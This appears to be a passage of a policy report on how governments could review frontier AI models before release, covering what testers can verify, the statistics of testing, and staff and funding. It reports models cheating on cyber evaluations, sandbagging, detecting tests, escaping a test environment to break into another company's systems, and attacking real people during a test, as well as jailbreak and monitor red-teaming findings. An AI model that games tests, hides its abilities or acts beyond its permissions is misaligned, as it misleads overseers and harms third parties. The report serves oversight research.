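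Held-out tests, whose content the developer has not seen, are the best defence against tuning a model to the test, but they become less useful once developers learn the questions. When a reviewer tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to see them. A small agency could share the cost of writing new questions with institutes in other countries, though a leak from one of them would spoil the test for all. Held-out questions also do not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. To address this, reviewers need tasks that closely resemble ordinary use, which take longer to build.

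Random audits help only if someone acts on the results. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General sampled 65 patent decisions that the patent office's quality team had faulted, and found that supervisors had left 23 of them uncorrected. The patent office also had a rule for identifying quality reviewers who were too lenient, but the rule could not flag anyone because its cut-off was below zero faults. An AI agency should decide in advance what follows a failed audit, and should also recheck some of the results its own staff have passed.

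The difficulty with fees is that applicants look for the cheaper route. Since January 2025, the USPTO has charged an extra $2,700 for a continuing application filed more than six years after the first in its family, and $4,000 after nine years. It expected the surcharge to apply to about a fifth of continuing applications, and mainly wanted to recover examination costs, since late patents bring in fewer renewal fees. IPWatchdog's *USPTO’s Final Rule on FY 2025 Patent Fees Drops Divisive Proposals* (2024) reports that the office dropped a proposal to charge still more for third and later requests for continued examination. But a second request already costs $2,860, whereas a new application costs $2,000, so JD Supra's *USPTO Announces New Fee Schedule for 2025* suggests that applicants may file a continuation instead and save $860.

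An AI agency would have to treat an altered version of a failed model as a repeat filing, whatever the developer called it. No plausible fee would deter a large developer, but a fee could pay for the extra testing if the agency kept the money. The agency should also keep the earlier failure on file, so the developer has to explain what it changed. A strict limit on attempts would be riskier, because it would punish a developer that had repaired its model, and under a voluntary scheme the developer could skip the review and release the model anyway.

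An agency can quickly check that a released open-weight model is the one it tested, because a computer can compare the two files. Checking a hosted model, whose filters and instructions may change every week, takes longer. The agency can repeat a sample of its tests through an ordinary customer account, but someone has to investigate any different answer, since it may reflect chance or a harmless update.

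If a developer replaces the model or its main safeguards during the review, the reviewer should get a new review period long enough to test the changes. This would add days of work for the agency and delay the launch, so the law would have to exempt small repairs. Otherwise, developers would put off fixing faults until the review was over.

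## What can be checked in a model before release

A computer can settle some of a developer's claims in minutes, for example by comparing two model files. Other claims take experts weeks to settle, and no test before release can establish how a model will behave once millions of people use it. How much a reviewer can verify about any of these claims depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see.

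### Four levels of access

With interface access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests have worked this way, usually on checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that the developer offered before release. This is enough to catch a model doing something dangerous. But when a model refuses, the reviewer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it.

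Testers can answer that question by examining a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that companies will often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none under their agreements with the American testing centre.

A reviewer who holds the weights can also train the model further and study its internal activity. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Developers seldom allow it for their other models, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

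Access to internal information covers training logs, security arrangements and staff, usually at the company's offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators, despite working on site, could not query the model involved, which was the most direct evidence. They also report that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

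British and American testers can check a model before release only if the developer agrees. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal right of access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. It warns that the AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on goodwill, which does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release.

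### Nine claims, from easy to hard

The times below are rough estimates for a small, experienced team that already has the access it needs.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Access needed | Rough time | How the check can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filing is complete | Every required document is there, for a named version | The filing | Hours | A complete filing can be false |
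| The tested model is the one released | Matching weights, filters, instructions and tools | Weights, or internal records for a hosted model | Minutes for a file, days for a hosted service | The weights match but something around them has changed |
| The training compute is as stated | Chip logs that agree with the model's size and training data | Internal records | One to three weeks | The logs leave out a training run |
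| Reported benchmark scores can be reproduced | A rerun with the same settings | Interface | Days to two weeks | The model has learned the questions |
| The model reaches a dangerous capability | One confirmed success on a realistic task | Interface, preferably with safeguards removed | Days to weeks | The model cheated, or the task was too easy |
| The model does not reach it | None; strong attempts that fail only set a bound | Safeguards removed, ideally weights | Weeks to months | The testers did not draw out the model's full ability |
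| Its safeguards resist misuse | None; skilled attackers can only measure how much effort an attack takes | Interface, plus details of the safeguards | Weeks, then repeated | Someone invents a new attack |
| Its weights are secure | None; inspections and trial break-ins can only fail to find a way in | Internal records and the site | Months | The real thief is more skilled, or works there |
| It will behave as intended after release | None before release | Internal records and data on use | As long as people use the model | Users, tools and tasks change |

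### Claims that a reviewer can check against a record

A clerk can check that a filing is complete only if the rules list what it must contain. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that documentation requirements for AI are vaguer and less strictly enforced than those in fields such as healthcare, and that developers often treat record-keeping as an optional chore. The most useful records to require are those a company could not honestly recreate later, such as a log of every safety test with its date and the model version tested.

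A reviewer can check whether two copies of a model are identical by comparing the hashes of their files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file does. With a hosted model, the developer calculates the hash on its own servers, so the reviewer has to trust the result unless tamper-resistant hardware signs it. Even if the hashes match, the same weights with new instructions or tools make a different product. A mismatch may be harmless, because companies often serve a compressed copy of a model to save money, and its hash will differ from the original's even if its answers are nearly the same.

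Training compute matters because legal duties depend on it. For most language models, a good estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer reports 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. That gives 9 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 but just under California's 10^26.

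The reviewer can check this figure against the hardware. If 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, ran for 90 days at 40% of full speed, they performed about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the filing. If the logs showed 150 days, the total would be too high to match. This check misses any training on chips the developer did not list. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, so a developer this close to the threshold could cross it with work done in the final weeks.

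Reproducing a benchmark score requires the same questions, prompts, tools and computing budget. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use during a test changes its measured ability. Two laboratories that set different limits can therefore publish different scores for the same model, even if both are honest.

The American testing centre's work on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 shows that a government with a model's weights can assess its capabilities within two months. The centre, then still called CAISI, published its assessment in July 2026, the month after the model's release. It tested software, science and general knowledge, among other subjects, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. AISI reached a compatible result for cyber tasks alone,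 placing GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* solves a question of difficulty *b* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is two units better succeeds 88% of the time. Working backwards from the scores places every model on one scale. But overall ability is a kind of average, so a model that is six months behind in general could still be ahead at one dangerous task. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce CAISI's results, because CAISI has not yet published a detailed description of PortBench, one of the benchmarks it used.

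### Finding a dangerous capability

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best documented government finding that a model has a dangerous ability. AISI's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of task. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. On the 32-step corporate attack mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

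AISI gave each attempt on the simulated networks a budget of up to 100 million tokens. It did not say how long the work took or on what terms Anthropic gave access, so another agency could not use the account to plan its own test. AISI did disclose that the networks had no active defenders and fewer security tools than many real ones, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

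One complete attack was enough to prove that the model could carry it out under those conditions. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

A successful result still needs checking, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model might find the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove, and the scoring software would record a successful attack. Someone has to review the record of what the model did, which for a run of many million tokens means searching it with software and studying the suspicious parts.

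### Failing to find one

Failure is much harder to interpret than success. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the equipment, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In AISI's tests a month later, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate attack in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An official who had concluded from the April result that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been out of date by mid-May.

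A single success in testing proves that a model has a capability, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because testers with more time, tools or money might have drawn it out. Drawing out a capability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

The amount a tester spends can by itself determine whether a model succeeds in a test. In the April test, AISI found that performance was still improving when the budget of 100 million tokens ran out. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts with 10 million tokens and in 30% with 100 million. A tester who makes ten attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no success with the smaller budget and a 3% chance with the larger one. A criminal group or a foreign government might spend more than either budget.

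A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting it. One team trained some models to sandbag, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a correct example of the task often recovered the hidden ability, but a reviewer with access only to the interface cannot do that.

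A finding of "no dangerous capability" should state the effort behind it so that other experts can judge it. For example, reviewers might report that two specialists worked for 15 days on a version without safeguards, with 100 million tokens for each attempt, and did not succeed. Reviewers should also ask for the developer's best tools and prompts, because the developer has usually had more time to learn what works on its model.

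Testing the imaginary filing's claim that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon is slow, even with the right experiment. The direct method is to give novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, let half of them use the model, and compare the groups. The research organisation Active Site published a trial of this kind in early 2026. It involved 153 novices and lasted eight weeks. A newer model may be on sale by the time such a trial ends.

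### What a clean run of tests is worth

Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty, and statistics can put a number on it. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, set this chance equal to 5% and solve. When *n* is large, the answer is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure along the way raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

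If users send a model a million risky requests a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in a million means one. One failure a day might be tolerable if the model produces an insult, but not if it produces a working recipe for a nerve agent.

Running three million trials is practical when each is a short question that software can mark. At 30 seconds each, with 1,000 running at once, they take 25 hours. Running that many trials of a long task is impractical. If each attempt on a cyber range costs $100, three million attempts cost $300 million, and somebody has to check the doubtful results.

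The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither is likely to be true. Testers usually write a small number of prompts and run each several times or in several wordings. If 300 trials consist of 30 prompts run ten times each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55.

The upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. NIST's guidance AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. A reviewer who did so would have to say how similar the prompts were to each other.

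Attackers violate the assumption even more, because they choose each attempt after seeing the result of the last. If one phrasing in a million gets past a filter, ordinary users will rarely find it. A program that tries three million random phrasings has a 95% chance of finding one, and a program that learns from near misses will need far fewer. The attacker can then reuse the successful phrasing and post it online, so a failure rate that was tiny in the test can become almost 100% for everyone who has read the post.

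All the trials may be clean because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.

### Safeguards and stolen weights

AISI's first trends report covered more than 30 models, according to Werner (2025), in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI found a universal jailbreak (one method of bypassing safeguards that works on many different harmful requests) for every frontier system it attacked. However, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours.

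"Resists misuse" is a poor standard because no tested system would have met it. A reviewer can check whether a system "withstood 100 hours of attack by specialists", though the number goes out of date as attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Testing of OpenAI's products in 2025 shows how deeper access helps testers find weaknesses. OpenAI reported in September that British testers had been attacking its safeguards against biological misuse since May. It gave them versions without safeguards, prototypes of new filters and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. They sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed the product in response. CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user.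 By combining the flaws with another attack, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had seen an early version, but it found the flaws in the released product. The British testers and CAISI both described their work as continuing, and neither certified that no weaknesses remained.

Filters and monitors do not protect an open-weight model, because users can switch them off. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for models that design proteins, but that the protection would not necessarily survive further training by someone who had the missing data. A reviewer should therefore attack an open-weight model by retraining it as well as by rewording prompts.

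If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, its safeguards are lost too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers founded, says in its *Issue Brief* that nobody can assure the safety of advanced AI without strong protection against theft. Reviewers can't check that protection by prompting the model. They have to find out where the copies are, who can open them and whether an alarm sounds when a large file leaves the company's systems, and then hire people to try to steal one. Even a good inspection leaves doubt, because the hired testers follow rules that a foreign intelligence service would ignore. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work inside the companies could later check weight security, but recommend starting with the controls on AI agents.

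### Behaviour after release

The hardest claim in the table to check is about the future. In other dangerous industries, companies make such claims in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases for AI an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber tests. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software. Anthropic had supplied that model to customers in June, so any check before release had either missed the tendency or not prevented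 it.

Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines which requirements in two checklists for governments that buy AI could be verified by experts. It found that monitoring a system is fairly easy once someone has chosen what to measure. But nobody will measure a problem they have not thought of, and an adversary who knows the measures can work around them.

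AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that models need attention earlier because risks now appear while developers are still building them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as technical guidance on gaps in the cycle of training and evaluation. AISI presents it as a contribution to future technical standards and says it does not want to impose requirements. The timing of these risks is a problem for any system built around the release date. If a model can break out of a test environment during training, a review that begins a month before launch comes too late to prevent the breakout, although the review may still show that the developer's controls are poor.

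### What fits into 30 days

Executive Order 14409 allows the American government up to 30 days with a covered model. On the first day, a prepared team could confirm that the filing is complete and record the hash of the weights. It could reproduce the main benchmark scores within two weeks. Throughout the month, it could search for dangerous cyber capabilities and attack the safeguards. It could also check the training compute if the developer had the logs ready. The team could reasonably expect to confirm dangers that the developer had described and to find some that the developer had not.

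Thirty days is too short for an eight-week trial with novices or a serious inspection of security. A team could start looking for evidence that a capability is absent, but it could establish only a weak bound in that time. A single setback could also use up the whole period. After its incident in August, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. If a developer's 30 days had fallen in September, they would have ended before AISI could run those tests.

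One solution is to start testing sooner. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Testers could begin on an early checkpoint and keep the last week for repeating the most important tests on the final version. They would waste some effort on faults that the developer was about to fix, but the extra weeks seem worth it.

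Another option is to do the slow work outside the 30 days. Security and record-keeping belong to the company more than to any one model, so a reviewer can inspect them on a regular schedule. An Illinois law goes some way towards this by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, but adds that the state still has to strengthen its means of assessment. If officials already knew that a company's logs were reliable and its weights well guarded, they could spend the 30 days before a release on the model.

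### After the approval

An approval is based on the version of the model that was tested. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints had the same name and were about a month apart, but the second completed a range that the first had failed to complete. Some of that difference could be luck, since there were so few attempts, but a reviewer who had approved the first checkpoint could not safely have assumed that the approval covered the second.

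New tools can have a similar effect without changing the weights. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI found that better tools and software around a model consistently raise its performance on cyber tasks. A chatbot that could only describe an attack may be able to carry it out once it has a web browser and a command line. An approval should therefore specify the version of the weights, the tools, the safeguards, the computing limit and the kinds of users it covers, much as a patent specifies exactly what its owner may claim.

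Retesting everything after each update would be impractical, since companies may change a product every week. A sensible compromise is a fixed set of automated tests that can run in a day, with a fuller review if the scores rise by more than a set amount or if the developer adds a powerful tool or weakens a safeguard. Developers already accept repeated testing in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies, which provide for evaluation during training and after deployment as well as before it.

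The approval could also expire, and sooner for a model that scored close to the limit. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Suppose the limit is 16 hours and a product scores four hours, two doublings below it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The margin would last 16 months at the first rate and a little over nine at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The trend compares successive models, so it applies to a product that the developer keeps upgrading. A model left unchanged with the same tools would use up the margin much more slowly.

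The developer of an open-weight model can't control how it is changed after release. Anyone can retrain it, connect it to new tools or give it a larger computing budget without having to tell the reviewer. Before clearing the release, the reviewer would have to test the model with the best tools available and leave a margin for tools built later.

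## Staff, money and time a review body would need

Most of the harder checks on a model take specialists several weeks, and the public bodies that would carry them out employ few specialists. The American centre, CAISSI, is the worst funded. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, while other accounts, such as Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, say $15 million. Weinbaum and Tellis of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explain the difference in a costing from May 2026. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan brings the yearly total to $15 million. Since the loan covered only two years, $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can count on.

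The president asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, of which $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier systems, including Chinese ones. IFP points out that officials prepared this request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Roll Call reported in June that the House bill to put the centre into law would also authorise funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

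The budget also limits how many people the centre can employ. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and a full cost of about $350,000 per employee. Its allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing raise that to roughly $450,000, so $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33.

The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that the AI researcher Collin Burns was ousted in April after four days in charge. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, as Axios reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting head since then.

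The reported halt in publication probably also makes recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations on published work. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 still appeared in July.

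### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, according to ABC News, which implies around $80 million a year. In October the government promised it an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or about $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury's announcement did not specify how many years the money would cover. If spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about two-thirds.

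Published staff numbers for the EU AI Office vary because they count different groups. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Times also found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

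The whole office may have about 165 people, including new contract staff such as lawyers, paralegals and technologists. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) gives that figure, but it appears on a site that seems to publish AI-written articles, so it needs confirming. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports 38 extra staff, who will watch for fake images and missing labels as well as dangerous capabilities, so only some of them will test frontier models.

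According to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks have asked the Commission to enlarge the 36-person team to 160 by 2030. AI Founders predicts that enforcement will mostly follow complaints until the team grows. The AI Office's first formal step, on 24 August, was to send model providers requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A few officials can write such a request in days, and the developer has to do most of the work of answering it, but officials in Brussels then have to judge whether the answer is true.

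### Hours for each release

The American patent office had 8,944 examiners at the end of the 2024 financial year and received about 527,000 new applications that year, according to GAO. That is 59 applications for each examiner, which would take about 1,180 hours at around 20 hours each.

An AI review body would have far fewer cases than a patent office. Suppose it has 30 staff, including 18 testers who each work 1,700 hours a year, and that five developers each submit five models or major updates a year. The body would then have 30,600 testing hours for 25 releases, or about 1,220 hours per release. That is slightly more time than a patent examiner spends on a whole year's applications.

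That sounds generous, but an examiner uses much the same method on all 59 applications, while AI testers have to look for several unrelated dangers and may have to invent the test. Let *R* be the number of releases a year, *F* the hours that each one needs for checking records and writing up the results, *k* the number of risk areas, and *h* the testing hours for each area. The body needs

*R* × (*F* + *k* × *h*) / 1,700

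testers. The results below assume that *F* is 200 hours.

| Releases a year | Risk areas | Hours for each area | Hours for each release | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 250 | 1,200 | 18 |
| 40 | 4 | 250 | 1,200 | 28 |
| 25 | 6 | 250 | 1,700 | 25 |
| 25 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,200 | 62 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,200 | 25 |

The depth of testing matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because evaluators rarely publish how long their work took. METR is a partial exception. Its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system took one person a little over 100 hours, and its study of one question, how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, took roughly 1,000. An allowance of 250 hours would cover about two of the shorter exercises. The body would need more than three times as many testers to study four risk areas for every release as thoroughly as METR studied that one question.

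The calculation also assumes that the testers spend all their time reviewing models, but someone has to build the tests. IFP's fullest budget includes $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the field. If 18 testers divided their time in the same proportions, they would have only about 440 hours to review each release.

An agency should probably budget for replacing its cyber tests every year. At first no model could solve the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises, but within about a year models could solve most of them. That experience casts doubt on IFP's expectation that the building work will shrink because a finished test can run "for many years" before it needs major changes. Tests of slower-moving subjects, such as laboratory skills, may last longer.

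### When several releases arrive together

When many reviews overlap, testers have much less time for each release than the annual average of 1,220 hours. If each review lasts 30 days and there are 25 a year, about two are open on an average day. If releases arrive at random, five or more are open at once about 6% of the time, or about three weeks a year. Each of the 18 testers works about 140 hours in 30 days, so with five reviews open, each release gets about 500 hours.

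Releases tend to cluster because companies respond to each other's launches. If half of the year's releases came within four months, five or more would be under review at once about 20% of the time in those months. The body would need 44 testers to give each release its full 1,220 hours with five under review at once. In quieter weeks, the extra testers could build new tests, inspect developers' security or check models already on sale. A body that can't afford that many testers could borrow staff from other agencies for a few weeks, but only if they already knew the tests and had permission to see the models.

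The patent office deals with a shortage of examiners by making applicants wait. The average time to a first decision fell from 20.5 to 19.9 months in the 2024 financial year and then rose to 22.6 months in 2025, according to Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). An AI reviewer with a fixed 30 days cannot extend the wait, so it has to test less when it is short of staff. Outsiders may not notice, because the review still finishes on time. A body with a fixed deadline should therefore publish the hours it spent on each release.

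### What costed proposals would buy

IFP priced two versions of the centre, based on the duties the administration's July 2025 AI plan gave it. A "limited" centre, at $26 million a year, could run its core tests on new American and foreign models but do little else. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million a year, could carry out all its duties under the plan, including more frequent tests and work with the intelligence agencies. At $450,000 a person, those budgets would cover about 57 and 185 people.

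The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an older and more expensive proposal with figures from mid-2025, would enlarge the centre to between 80 and 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million. Running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, or $840,000 to just over $1 million for each technical employee. That is about twice IFP's cost per person, partly because the larger body would also do its own safety research, warn the president in emergencies and run a highly secure computing centre.

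Sexton, writing for Third Way, wants at least $100 million a year. He notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has called for the same amount, as did the original draft of the Great American AI Act, a House bill.

All these estimates come from people who want a larger agency, and they cover a lot besides review before release. In IFP's equipped version, $10.2 million is for sharing findings, international standards and coordination with industry. A government that only wanted to review models could leave some of that out. But the estimates are of the same order of magnitude as Britain's current spending, which suggests they are not greatly inflated.

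### Pay, clearances and turnover

Funding helps only if a review body can recruit the right people. Leading developers pay experienced researchers far more than $195,200, the ordinary federal ceiling, and often add shares. IFP says senior researchers and team leaders will need salaries above that ceiling, which special pay scales allow. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests direct hiring, which skips much of the usual federal process, and bonuses for staff who stay. Developers will still outbid an agency most of the time. The agency can offer early access to unreleased models and work that matters to the public, but both become less attractive when directors keep leaving and staff can't publish.

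Testers in the classified part of the American process need security clearances to see secret benchmarks. Clearances commonly take six months or more at the highest levels and normally require US citizenship, which many of the best AI researchers in the United States don't have. If a third of the 18 testers leave each year and each replacement waits six months before doing useful work, the body loses the equivalent of three testers, and the testing time available for each release falls from 1,220 hours to 1,020.

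An agency can reduce the loss by keeping some of its work unclassified, so that new staff can start on general tests while they wait. It can also borrow staff. IFP mentions temporary assignments from universities and similar bodies, and loans from other federal agencies, whose staff may already hold clearances. IFP calls these piecemeal solutions, too small to sustain even its limited version of the centre. Borrowed staff also leave eventually, and the agency loses what they have learned about getting the most out of a particular developer's models.

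Outside companies can supply finished tests. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first it has made in partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). This means the centre doesn't have to hire a full team of chemists. But a test is no longer held out once it is published. Scale also earns much of its money from AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, so the centre should keep some questions that Scale has never seen.

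### Computing costs

Running the tests is fairly cheap. Each attempt on a simulated network costs $100 to $500 at the British institute's limit of 100 million tokens and an assumed price of $1 to $5 per million. Ten attempts at each of 20 long tasks would cost $20,000 to $100,000 for one model and $500,000 to $2.5 million for 25 models. The $2.5 million is a quarter of CAISI's yearly allocation but about 3% of the equipped budget. IFP sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $5.7 million a year in the equipped version.

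Developers can provide the computing free by letting testers use their servers, at the risk that they see the test questions.

Holding a copy of the weights costs far more, because the agency has to protect it from foreign intelligence services. A Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate that a secure testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 used to train one of Meta's models in 2024. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, even 512 would cost about $20 million. Most of the set-up money must therefore go to other things, presumably the building, its defences and the research needed to design them. The memo recommends a site with no connection to outside networks, built to the highest security level proposed by the research organisation RAND, and warns that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories meet the necessary standard.

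According to the memo, if the government cannot build such a site in time, the agency will not be able to hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit its tests. Testers would have to work inside the developer's systems or, for less sensitive tests, at one of the Energy Department's laboratories. Working at the developer's site avoids making another copy of the weights that could be stolen. It is probably the better choice for a small agency, provided the law lets testers retrain the model there and take their results away.

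### Who should pay

Developers could easily afford the whole cost. The equipped budget of $84 million, divided among 25 releases, comes to about $3.4 million each. The harder problem is that charging fees would give the review body a financial interest in whatever triggers them.

Applicants and patent owners fund the American patent office, but it collects issue and renewal fees only on patents it has granted. Frakes and Wasserman have argued that this gives the office a financial reason to grant more patents. An AI agency that charged for each approval would have the same incentive. Charging for each submission would be safer, although developers might then bundle several changes into one release.

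A yearly levy that developers owe regardless of their review results would be better than either. New York has already decided that large developers will fund its new office. But with so few companies, the agency may still depend on each one. If five developers shared an $84 million budget equally and one moved abroad or left a voluntary scheme, the agency would lose about $17 million, enough to pay for 37 people. Congress could provide a reserve of a year's income, or pay for the core staff from taxes and use the levy only for extra testing.

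Industry funding can also come with conditions. Congress renews the law on the FDA's review fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including its deadlines, with the drug companies that pay the fees. Patients' groups take part in some of the discussions. If an AI agency's funding also had to be renewed every few years, developers could press for shorter reviews each time.

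Fee funding does not protect an agency from government staff cuts. The US patent office is funded by user fees, yet on 30 September 2025 it dismissed about 1% of its 14,000 employees during a federal campaign of staff cuts, as Wolf Greenfield notes. Most of the jobs were in communications and public engagement, with some in patent units.

Gifts are a less visible form of dependence. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That compares with £100 million of public money for the lab. In America, IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help pay for NIST's work, including fellowships at the testing centre. These arrangements may be sensible for research, but a body that decides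 whether OpenAI or Anthropic may release a model should not need gifts from either company to keep its tests running.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund outside assessors, because companies now base their safety claims on tests they run themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen.

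### Whether AI tools can stretch a small staff

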